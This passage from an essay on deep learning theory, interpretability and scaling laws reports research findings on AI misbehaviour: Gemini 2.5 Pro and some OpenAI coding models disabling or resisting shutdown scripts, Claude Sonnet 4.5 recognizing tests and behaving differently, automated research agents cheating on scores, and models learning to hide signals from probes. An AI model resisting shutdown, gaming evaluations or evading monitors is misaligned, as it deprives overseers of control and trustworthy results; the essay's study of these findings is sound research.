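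Their argument is about hand-written rules of language, which physicists who study networks don't write. A law for a whole system can also be simple when its parts are complicated, as with the pressure of a gas, and scaling laws are simple even for language models. The argument is a stronger objection to the hope of finding a short formula for the algorithm inside a language model. If describing English takes 1,700 pages of rules, a network that writes good English presumably contains something at least as long. The argument is also a problem for theories of training that need a description of the data before they can predict anything, such as the theory of deep linear networks.

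### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) looks back on 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that can use more computation win in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In 1997, a chess computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching an enormous number of positions. This dismayed the many researchers who had spent years putting human understanding of chess into their programs. The same thing happened in the board game Go about 20 years later, through search and programs that learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods had already beaten programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton says that built-in knowledge always helps at first, but then progress stalls, and the breakthrough comes from search and learning on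 a larger scale.

Sutton objects to building human knowledge into systems, such as putting a list of good openings in a chess program. Pragmatists often cite his essay against theory in general, but his objection doesn't apply to the formula that gives the learning rates at which the one-weight network fails, because the formula describes training and adds nothing to the network. Engineers can use a scaling law to plan how to spend a computing budget, which helps them do what Sutton recommends.

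Some physicists do build in the kind of knowledge he thinks researchers should leave out. He lists symmetries as an example, and physicists have helped design networks that respect them. He acknowledges that modern image networks still use convolution, which builds in locality by applying the same small filter across the image. Transformers don't need such a filter and have since matched or beaten those networks on many image tasks, which is further evidence for his view.

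Sutton also calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and thinks researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe them. If this is also true of trained networks, the clean algorithms found in networks trained on modular addition are exceptions, and researchers won't find similar ones in language models. But Sutton's history is about which programs succeeded, and he writes little about attempts to analyse them. He objects to building human discoveries into programs partly because it makes it harder "to see how the discovering process can be done". Simon and colleagues are trying to explain that process, so on this point Sutton is closer to them than to people who think engineers need no theory.

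His remark that "Time spent on one is time not spent on the other" does apply to theorists, since a researcher who spends a year on equations could have run experiments instead. Whether experiments would have been a better use of that year depends on what theory has produced.

### The experiment with random labels

*Quick Paper Review* reports widespread pessimism about deep learning theory among both people who build AI systems and academics, including some who used to work on theory. Part of the reason is a 2016 experiment that undermined the main theory of the time.

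That theory, statistical learning theory, concerns the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. Suppose that training picks one of N possible models after seeing n random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every one of the models is at most

√( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

For 1,000 possible models, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 0.01, or 1 percentage point. A model that is wrong on 3% of its training examples will almost certainly be wrong on no more than about 4% of new ones. The guarantee weakens as the number of possible models grows, because a large enough collection contains models that fit the training data by luck. A network with 1,649,402 weights of 32 bits each has about 2 to the power of 53 million possible settings. With the same 50,000 examples, the formula gives 19, or 1,900 percentage points. An error rate can't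 be off by more than 100 points, so this guarantee is worthless.

Theorists had subtler measures than counting weights. These measured the capacity of a model class, meaning its ability to fit any data at all. By these measures, too, networks with millions of weights should have generalized badly, but they generalized well. Many theorists hoped a better measure would show that networks were simpler than they looked.

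Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested networks on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. (The team included Recht, who shared the award with Rahimi a year later.) They first trained each network normally, then replaced every label with a random one, so that a picture of a frog might be labeled a truck, and trained again with the same settings. The networks could now only memorize the answers, but all of them still reached at least 99.3% accuracy on the training pictures.

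| Network | Weights | Accuracy on new pictures after training on true labels | After training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small version of Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Small version of AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 10.61% |

Guessing gets 10% of the pictures right. The Inception network's accuracy was about 14 points lower on new pictures than on training pictures when the labels were true, and about 90 points lower when they were random. However capacity is measured, a guarantee that depends only on the network and the training procedure has to cover both cases, so the limit it sets on the gap must be at least about 90 points, which is useless for the network trained on true labels.

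Zhang and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that weight decay and similar techniques keep the network simple. Without weight decay or random cropping of the pictures, Inception's accuracy on new pictures fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. The networks could also fit labels attached to pure noise instead of real images. In a test on over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

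### How much theory the experiment killed

In April 2026, the reviewer behind *Quick Paper Review* returned to this experiment in *The paper that killed deep learning theory*. The reviewer concedes that the title exaggerates, since no single paper kills a field, but argues that this one did more than any other to end the optimism of the time. When a reader asked what would have vindicated the older theory, the reviewer answered that the networks could have failed to fit random labels, or needed perhaps 100 times as many steps. They needed only 1.5 to 3.5 times as many, so the theory failed a fair test.

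Another reader objected that a standard 2014 textbook already described a solution. Theorists can divide a large class of models into smaller classes and give a stronger guarantee when training produces a model from a simple class. On this view, gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, and theorists only have to find the right measure of simplicity. The size of the weights was a natural candidate, but Zhang and colleagues had found a case in which a model with larger weights generalized better. A sequel, *The other paper that killed deep learning theory*, describes a 2019 paper by Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter as the end of attempts to rescue the guarantees by making them depend on the data.

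Researchers are still searching for a measure of simplicity, but in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn are unconvinced by the results. In the older theory, a theorem connected the simplicity of a class of models to generalization. The newer accounts call an individual model simple because it has, for example, small weights or a short description, but no theorem connects those properties to generalization. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that these accounts rely on the word "simplicity" in place of a theorem. Ten years after the experiment, there is still no generally accepted explanation of why networks succeed on new data.

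This poor record comes mostly from statisticians and computer scientists who wanted worst-case guarantees. Physicists calculate what typically happens, and their calculations can take the labels into account. The theory of lazy networks, for example, predicts good performance when the labels follow patterns the network learns easily, and chance performance when the labels are random. It passes the test that the older guarantees failed, although it covers only networks that learn no features.

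In reply to the post, one reader compared theorists of deep learning to physicists before the Second World War who wanted to understand the sun. Those physicists had idealized models, limits and an exact account of hydrogen. None of these explained the sun, but the reader argued that it would have been a mistake to give up. The author answered that physicists of the 1930s knew what the sun was made of and roughly where its energy came from, while theorists today know nothing comparable about how training produces capable systems. A closer parallel might be Lord Kelvin, who calculated in the nineteenth century that the sun was about 20 million years old, though fossils suggested that it was far older. More work with the same physics would not have helped him, because he didn't know about radioactivity or relativity.

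The comparison with Kelvin is a good argument against refining the old guarantees, but a weaker one against starting from different ideas. The author accepts this distinction and wants more research on theory, but thinks the ambitions of learning mechanics are now so low "as to be uninteresting". After reading more of the papers that Simon and colleagues cite, the author became slightly more positive, at least about the theory of networks that learn features at infinite width.

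### Better algorithms and AI theorists

Scale alone doesn't explain recent progress. Anthropic said in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains.

Gains from better algorithms did not necessarily come from theory. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a model needs to reach a given score, so a trick found by trial and error counts as much as one derived from an equation. Simon and colleagues mention some training algorithms with theoretical motivations, but their admission about trial and error suggests that theory contributed only a small share of the gains.

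AI systems are also becoming good at theory. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected 50 problems that physicists had solved but never published, each of which would take a leading expert about a day. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first appeared to solve nearly 90% of them. When the team showed it the human solutions, it found subtle errors in several of them. Its final score was 49 out of 50, and each correct answer cost less than $3 on average. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, keeps AI agents working on research around the clock. Another physicist reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had reproduced the core of his doctoral thesis in 10 hours, work that had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculations.

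If this continues, a person who spends the next ten years on a theory of neural networks may finish long after an AI system has found a better one. Raju distinguishes open research from well-defined calculations, where he thinks AI already does as well as people can. Kagan-Kans adds that physics depends on experiments in the real world. The argument is stronger for neural networks than for most of physics because experiments on them run on computers, so an AI system can form a hypothesis, derive a prediction and test it without waiting for a telescope or a particle accelerator.

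Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful and will become more so in the near term. They also think AI working in isolation is unlikely to suddenly solve deep learning theory, and expect breakthroughs to come from people working with AI. Finally, they argue that people will need a theory they can understand if they are to oversee AI systems.

*Quick Paper Review* finds this the weakest part of their paper, mainly because its author doubts that present theory is useful. The second reply is a forecast, and Raju's results make it less certain. He expected his test to challenge AI systems, but GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly before he released it. The third reply is better, since a company can't responsibly leave all the checking to the systems that need checking. But overseers need to understand the theory, not discover it themselves. They could test an AI system's formula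 against new training runs, as Liu tested his own prediction about grokking.

The argument is also about who will do the theory, and it leaves open whether physics-style reasoning works. If an AI system explained generalization with toy models, limits and a few equations, it would show that the physicists' method works, even if no physicist wrote the equations. AI systems that do research cheaply could equally help the engineers, because they can try thousands of variations on a training method without understanding why any of them works.

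## The view that interpretability should be judged by practical tasks

Neel Nanda and his colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds numbers on a clock face. He now runs a team at Google DeepMind that has stopped trying to explain whole networks in that way. In December 2025 the team announced that it would judge its research by whether it measurably helps with concrete safety problems, an approach it calls pragmatic interpretability. Unlike the engineering pragmatists, the team still studies what happens inside networks, but it wants evidence from outside interpretability that an explanation is useful.

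### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Mechanistic interpretability originally aimed to take a trained network apart completely, much as a programmer might recover the source code of a finished program. Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, describes the parts as features, weights and circuits in his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. A feature is a recognizable property of the input, such as a curve or a car. Weights connect features, and a circuit is a combination of features and weights. If researchers could list every circuit in a language model, they could check that none served to deceive users.

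Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The presumed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping patterns of activity. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) treats superposition as the problem to solve first.

In 2022 a team at Anthropic that included Olah and the physicists Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish studied superposition in a toy model. In one version, a tiny network had to compress five features into two neurons and then recover them. When all the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five as directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon.

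The five features, A to E, are arranged in order around the pentagon. To read a feature, the network measures how far the activity of the two neurons points in that feature's direction. If only A is on, the measurement is 1 for A, 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. The network can then subtract 0.31 from each measurement and set negative results to zero, which leaves only A.

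| Features that are on | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A and C are both on, the network outputs B, which is off, instead of A and C. Superposition is therefore only worthwhile if features rarely occur together. That is plausible for language, since any one sentence involves very few of the things a model has learned about.

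If large networks store features like this, researchers can try to reverse the compression by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activity h of one layer and computes f = ReLU(Wh + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The entries of f, called latents, far outnumber those of h. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activity as ĥ = Vf + c. Training minimizes |h − ĥ|² plus a penalty that grows with the number of active latents, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild h from only a few latents at a time. Ideally, each latent matches one feature, which would be like recovering A to E from the two neurons.

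### The test against simple probes

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a layer's activity from a given number of latents. Nanda (2025) says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he learned little in the first half of that year, because he couldn't tell whether a better score made the technique more useful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has since shown that a good score can mislead, as a good fit did in modular addition. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

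In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Nanda's team, compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe on a task from outside interpretability, detecting whether a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes the activity of a model's layer as input instead of the model's words. It multiplies each number in that activity by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples.

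The model was Gemma 2, with 9 billion weights, and the training set had 4,046 prompts. Smith and colleagues disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. They also turned some alarming text into harmless requests, for instance by asking only how many words it contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with disguises that were not in the training set. The team expected the sparse autoencoders to do well on this test because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should have less chance to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

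Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the unfamiliar set, the linear probe scored the harmful one higher 99.9% of the time. No single latent could fit even the training data. Classifiers with about 20 latents fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the autoencoders further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

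The autoencoders lost information, which was part of the problem. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activity scored about 0.2 points out of 100 lower on familiar prompts than one trained on the original activity, and nearly 5 points lower on unfamiliar prompts.

The autoencoders did help expose a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have relied on punctuation. Smith and colleagues removed this clue and others like it, which presumably helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, could find such flaws with simpler methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing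 once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

It isn't clear why the autoencoders did worse. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simpler features, or the autoencoders may have learned those features badly. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes such failures to training data that does not determine which features should carry over to new situations, rather than to sparse autoencoders themselves.

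The result is also less damaging to the theory of superposition than to the tool. A linear probe relies only on the usual assumption that a feature is a direction in a network's activity, so its success is good evidence that at least this concept has such a direction. Probes are also useful in practice, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has added them to Gemini models in production.

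### Google DeepMind's method

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the team gave up on complete reverse-engineering. Sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of going away. When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts compensate, which undermines the kind of removal experiment that worked well on modular addition. The behaviour that now matters most involves long chains of reasoning and the use of tools, which existing techniques handle badly. The team suspects that a large network contains some clear structure along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb, on which researchers have made little progress. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda said his view of the field had moved from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal".

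Under the new method, a project starts from a goal that matters for safety, such as preventing models from behaving differently when someone is testing them. The models that matter most do not exist yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model. A proxy is good enough if success on it would make them think they were closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as rewriting the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing its activity, or steering, which means adding or subtracting a chosen pattern of activity while the model runs. They develop something more elaborate only when these fail.

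The team aims to spend about two weeks exploring out of curiosity, then look for a task that would confirm what it has found. If it can't find one, it can extend the time once before moving on.

The method worked especially well in a case of apparent disobedience. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied, so they did not need to look inside the network. The explanation may not hold for every model, since another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

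These rules leave less room for physics-style work. The team does not recommend exploring in toy models or very small language models, because a researcher can easily spend months on a quirk that large models don't share. It would still accept a complicated theory that beat simpler methods on a worthwhile task.

### Steering a model that recognizes tests

Both Nanda and the team's announcement rely heavily on an experiment by another company. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios in which it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence. The model never did, but in more than 80 of them it wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to real use.

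In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers used steering to suppress the model's awareness that it was being tested. They made four steering patterns by taking the difference between the model's activity on a sentence such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and its activity on the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". Ten more patterns came from the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Subtracting any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. With the most effective patterns, it misbehaved in 8% or 9% of the scenarios. With most of the others, it misbehaved in 0% to 5%, and with ten randomly chosen latents it never did. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% without any steering.

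Google DeepMind concludes that partial understanding and a simple method were enough to repair a broken safety test. That is fair, but the result was less clear than its account suggests. The roughly 8% it quotes is the maximum over all the patterns. Steering produced only one or a few bad actions in 50 scenarios in a test about sabotaging research, and none in a test about financial crime. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that the patterns affected the model's ethics directly or made it reason less well.

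Subtracting two prompts worked about as well as anything, which supports Nanda's claim that ambitious reverse-engineering was useless here. But Anthropic had used a sparse autoencoder to find that a latent for "fake or suspicious content" grew more active on these scenarios during training. In longer automated tests, suppressing that latent was among the most effective interventions. This fits the team's own conclusion that autoencoders are good at finding things nobody thought to look for. Also, by the team's account, the project began when researchers at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, rather than from a proxy task.

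Anthropic tried the technique again on its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, steering again reduced talk of tests but had little effect on misbehaviour. Hua guesses that changes in training had made the model's good behaviour depend less on suspecting a test. Alternatively, the steering might have failed to suppress the awareness that affected behaviour. These explanations have opposite implications for safety, and choosing between them would require a better understanding of the model.

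### Reducing failures by experiment alone

AI agents can now run the pragmatists' cycle of trial and measurement by themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with jailbreaks, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods and testing each method with about half an hour of training on a single chip.

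The agents' score was the geometric mean of the shares of possible improvement they achieved on several benchmarks. With two benchmarks, a method that achieved 64% on one and 4% on the other would score 16%, compared with an ordinary average of 34%. This made it hard to win by exploiting a single test. In all ten cases the winning method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

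Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the agents picked the best of about 150 scored attempts, while the researchers could not test or revise their ideas.

Making a model deceive or flatter people less did not require anyone to work out why it did so. This is strong evidence that an explanation is unnecessary for faults that a benchmark can measure. But the agents drew on earlier research. Their methods against jailbreaks involved editing the "refusal direction", a direction in a model's activity that controls whether it refuses a request, which Nanda and other interpretability researchers had reported in 2024. In one comparison on flattery, agents achieved 29.4% of the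 possible improvement with a literature review and 20.7% without one, though each figure comes from a single run.

The study doesn't cover faults without a benchmark, and Chen and colleagues list new and rare failures as a problem for their approach because the agents would have nothing to improve against. The study's monitors also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Such cheating is harder to notice in research without clear scores. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that automated research could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems detect, even if no system intends sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score is a mild example of a good but misleading result.

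### The case for full understanding

Four days after Nanda's team announced its change of course, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, where each printout gives a little information and may mislead. A debugger, which lets the programmer watch the program run, can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks researchers will need something similar when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as they would if a model were deliberately hiding its aims.

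He also argues that a fix without an explanation may stop working on a later model without warning. The experience with Claude Opus 4.5 supports this. A reader of his post adds that if developers train a model until a probe no longer detects anything bad, the model may learn to hide the signal instead of changing its behaviour. Full understanding might be harder to evade, though nobody has shown this.

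Gao's evidence of progress comes from simpler circuits. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model picks the right name to complete a sentence. Their circuit used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 in total, and left out much of the network. Gao's team trains models in which most connections are zero, and can explain behaviour of similar complexity in these models with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

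The team designed these new models to be easy to read, so the comparison is not quite fair, as Gao admits. He also says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding anyone has devised. He next aims to produce a readable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018. Google DeepMind sees no sign that such methods will become cheap enough for the largest models.

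One pragmatist replied to Gao that full understanding is unattainable because AI systems absorb more detail about the world than anyone can hold in their head. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, they argued, because a complete answer has to rule out hidden structure anywhere else in the network. If Gao would settle for answers that are merely more reliable, the pragmatist saw no reason to call the programme ambitious. This is a good objection to "full understanding" as a standard, but it doesn't weaken the debugger argument, since programmers use debuggers on software that no one person fully understands. The pragmatist still wanted ambitious work to continue and thought much of it more likely to apply to very different future systems. Google DeepMind likewise calls this work "one bet among several", so the two sides mostly disagree about how many people should do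 it.

### Whether proxy scores crowd out understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay by yogesh, argues that the pragmatic approach is unstable. Researchers who look inside a model must do extra work that their competitors avoid, but still have to beat those competitors on the same task. The projects that survive will be those that raised a score, whether or not anyone learned how the model works, and over time people will recognize only better scores as progress.

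His example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, introduced in May 2026, which translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Anthropic warned that the sentences might describe things that are not in the activity, and that nobody can trace a sentence back to the part of the activity it came from. Such a tool could wrongly indicate that a model was thinking about being tested.

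Nanda's team had anticipated part of this complaint. A proxy task can test understanding directly. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Researchers could check the translator the same way, by comparing its sentences with a known goal. So the translator example shows a need for better tests more than a flaw in testing. The worry about incentives is harder to dismiss, because a scientist who learns something true but not yet useful has nothing to show after two weeks.

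Proxies can also mislead the people who use them. The sympathetic review *Balancing Rigor and Utility* warns of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable as people optimize for it. The team's own example is a lie detector that only detects when a model openly plans to lie, which would do very well on an easy benchmark but miss a model that lies more carefully. The team recommends checking regularly whether the proxy still tracks the goal, but that takes judgement, which the proxy was supposed to make less necessary.

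David Bau, an interpretability researcher, objects to the limit on curiosity. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares pragmatic interpretability to the glassmakers of Murano, who made excellent spectacles around 1600. Galileo ground his own lenses from their glass and showed the Venetian Senate distant ships, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, with no practical reason to do so, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader pointed out that Galileo had a scientific question in mind, whether the Earth moves, and Bau revised the text to say so. Galileo also worked out what the moons were within about a week of first seeing them, so a time limit might not have prevented the discovery.

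The team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to pursue it, but thinks too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it. The team doesn't count how many researchers do such work, and admits that it finds this hard to judge.

Sparse autoencoders support Bau's argument better than the example of Galileo does. They came into use because of a toy model with two neurons, the kind of setting the team now advises against, and the first well-known results on a language model followed about a year later. Physicists have since used superposition to explain scaling laws too. The pragmatists can answer that neuroscientists already knew the underlying technique, sparse coding, in the 1990s, and that interpretability researchers spent more than a year improving autoencoders before comparing them properly with a linear probe. That is a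 good argument for testing a tool as soon as it exists, but a weaker one for a two-week limit on toy models, because the toy model gave people the reason to build the tool.

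## Whether equations have changed how networks are built

Sparse autoencoders, which came out of a toy model with two neurons, are tools for inspecting existing networks. Theorists also hope to change how engineers build networks. Simon and colleagues think this has begun. They point to scaling laws, rules for carrying a learning rate from a small network to a large one, a few training algorithms, and methods for tracing a model's output back to the training examples that influenced it. *Quick Paper Review* finds the list weak. Engineers told the reviewer that academic theories of training had not helped them with large language models, and the reviewer thinks theorists have mostly used those theories to explain results they already knew.

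An application counts in favour of physics-style reasoning only if the reasoning helped produce it. Engineers might have found the same thing by trial and error, or a physicist might have had a good idea that didn't depend on physics. Scaling laws are the most influential example, and one of those where it is hardest to tell whether the reasoning contributed.

### A law for the loss of language models

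A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how this loss depends on the number of weights, N. When neither data nor training time was the limiting factor, they found

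L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

| Weights | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.37 | 3.4% |
| 100 million | 2.83 | 5.9% |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9.3% |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 13.6% |

Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84. Someone who had trained only the two smaller models could multiply 2.83 by 2.83/3.37 to predict a loss of 2.38 for a billion weights. The loss falls slowly, since halving it takes about 9,000 times as many weights. But as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the law became influential because it holds over many orders of magnitude, so researchers can use cheap models to predict the performance of a very expensive one.

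Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. With the number of weights fixed, the shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The law relating loss to the number of weights also became much cleaner when they left out the embedding weights, which turn each token into a list of numbers. They found similar laws for the amount of data and computation, and compared them to the ideal gas law, which leaves out most details of the molecules.

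Kaplan (2025) traced the scaling work to "the dumbest possible question" in *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a talk to young founders. People kept saying that big data was important, and he wanted to know how big the data should be and how much it helped. When AI researchers told him that learning converged exponentially, he asked whether they were sure it wasn't a power law. The answer matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for a larger model. If the loss approached its floor exponentially as networks grew, further growth would soon be pointless, while under a power law each tenfold increase brings the same 16% reduction. Kaplan took from physics the practice of looking for the largest trends and making them precise, though he says he didn't literally apply quantum field theory to AI.

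Others had asked similar questions before Kaplan. In 1993 a group at Bell Labs that included the physicist Sara Solla used results from small training sets to predict errors on large ones. Kaplan and colleagues cite work from 2001 that found power laws relating performance to the amount of data. They say that among the studies closest to theirs is one from 2017, in which Joel Hestness and his colleagues at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, found power laws in translation, language modelling, and image and speech recognition. So the discovery didn't require a physicist. But Kaplan and colleagues measured the trend over a much wider range, reduced it to a few variables and turned it into advice about how to spend a training budget.

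### Dividing a computing budget

Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a model with N weights trained on D tokens needs a total computation of C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed computing budget, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text only as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the budget should make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this seems to contradict their exponents for loss, by which extra data lowers the loss faster than extra weights. The explanation is that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. The advice influenced the sizes of GPT-3 and several later models. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on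 300 billion tokens.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that these models were too large for the amount of text they had seen. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights and estimated the best division in three ways. One was to fit the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The two exponents turn out to be similar, which makes the best division easy to find. If α = β, making the model 1% larger and the data 1% smaller cuts the second term by α percent and raises the third by α percent. At the best division these changes cancel, so A/N^α equals B/D^α, and therefore

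D/N = (B/A)^(1/α)

The compute budget does not appear in this formula, so the best number of tokens per weight is the same for small and large budgets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives B ≈ 2.85A and α ≈ 0.35 as values that reproduce the usual rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per weight, since 2.85^(1/0.35) ≈ 20.

DeepMind had used 5.76 × 10²³ operations to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights. At 20 tokens per weight, training a model with N weights takes 120N² operations, so the same amount of computation should go to a model with about 69 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained almost exactly this model and called it Chinchilla. It outperformed Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests, and took less computation to run because it was smaller.

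Porian, Wortsman and colleagues later used over 900 training runs to find the cause of the disagreement. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), they reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected the method step by step. On one dataset, the exponent for model size changed as follows.

| Method | Exponent | Increase in model size for ten times the budget |
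|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.84 | 6.8 times |
| Count the computation in the output layer | 0.71 | 5.1 times |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 4.0 times |
| Also tune the training settings for each model size | 0.50 | 3.1 times |

Warmup is the early part of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 experiments it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the smallest models should have trained in total. Small models therefore seemed to need more text than they really did, and the best model size seemed to grow too fast as compute increased. Porian and colleagues found little effect from the way the learning rate falls later in training, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed.

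The first correction is the most awkward for physicists, because their preference for the variable that gives the cleanest law seems to have contributed to a costly mistake. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding weights because the law looked simpler without them, and they probably ignored the output layer's compute for the same reason. In small models, that layer accounted for most of the compute. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also attributes the mistake to leaving out embedding weights, combined with using small models.

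The 2020 paper noted that its laws contradicted each other at very large scale, because the recommended amount of data grew too slowly for the loss to keep falling at the predicted rate. It conjectured that the point where the laws crossed, at around a trillion weights and a trillion tokens, might be where a model had learned everything it could from text. With the later exponent, the conflict almost vanishes, because data that grows as C^0.5 allows the loss to fall as C^−0.048, close to the predicted C^−0.050. The contradiction may have been a sign that the recommended division was wrong.

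Developers now deliberately train smaller models on more tokens than the 20-token rule recommends, because people use a popular model so often that running it can cost more than training it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. The best ratio also depends on the text, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites a finding that better data needs fewer tokens per weight.

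The method of extrapolating from small models has lasted longer than any particular ratio. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), researchers with too little text had to decide how many times to repeat it. The best number changed with model size, so they used models of 35 to 80 million weights to narrow the options to three before training at 520 million. When they tested the full range at that size on two datasets, the three included the best option both times. Kaplan says he mostly uses scaling laws to detect faults. When a model's loss is higher than predicted, he first suspects a mistake in the training.

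Scaling laws have therefore changed how companies build networks, for better and for worse. Researchers found and corrected these laws by measurement, so engineering pragmatists can fairly claim them too. They are physics-style reasoning in the sense that Boyle's law is physics, but they don't support the idea that practical results come from deriving equations from first principles.

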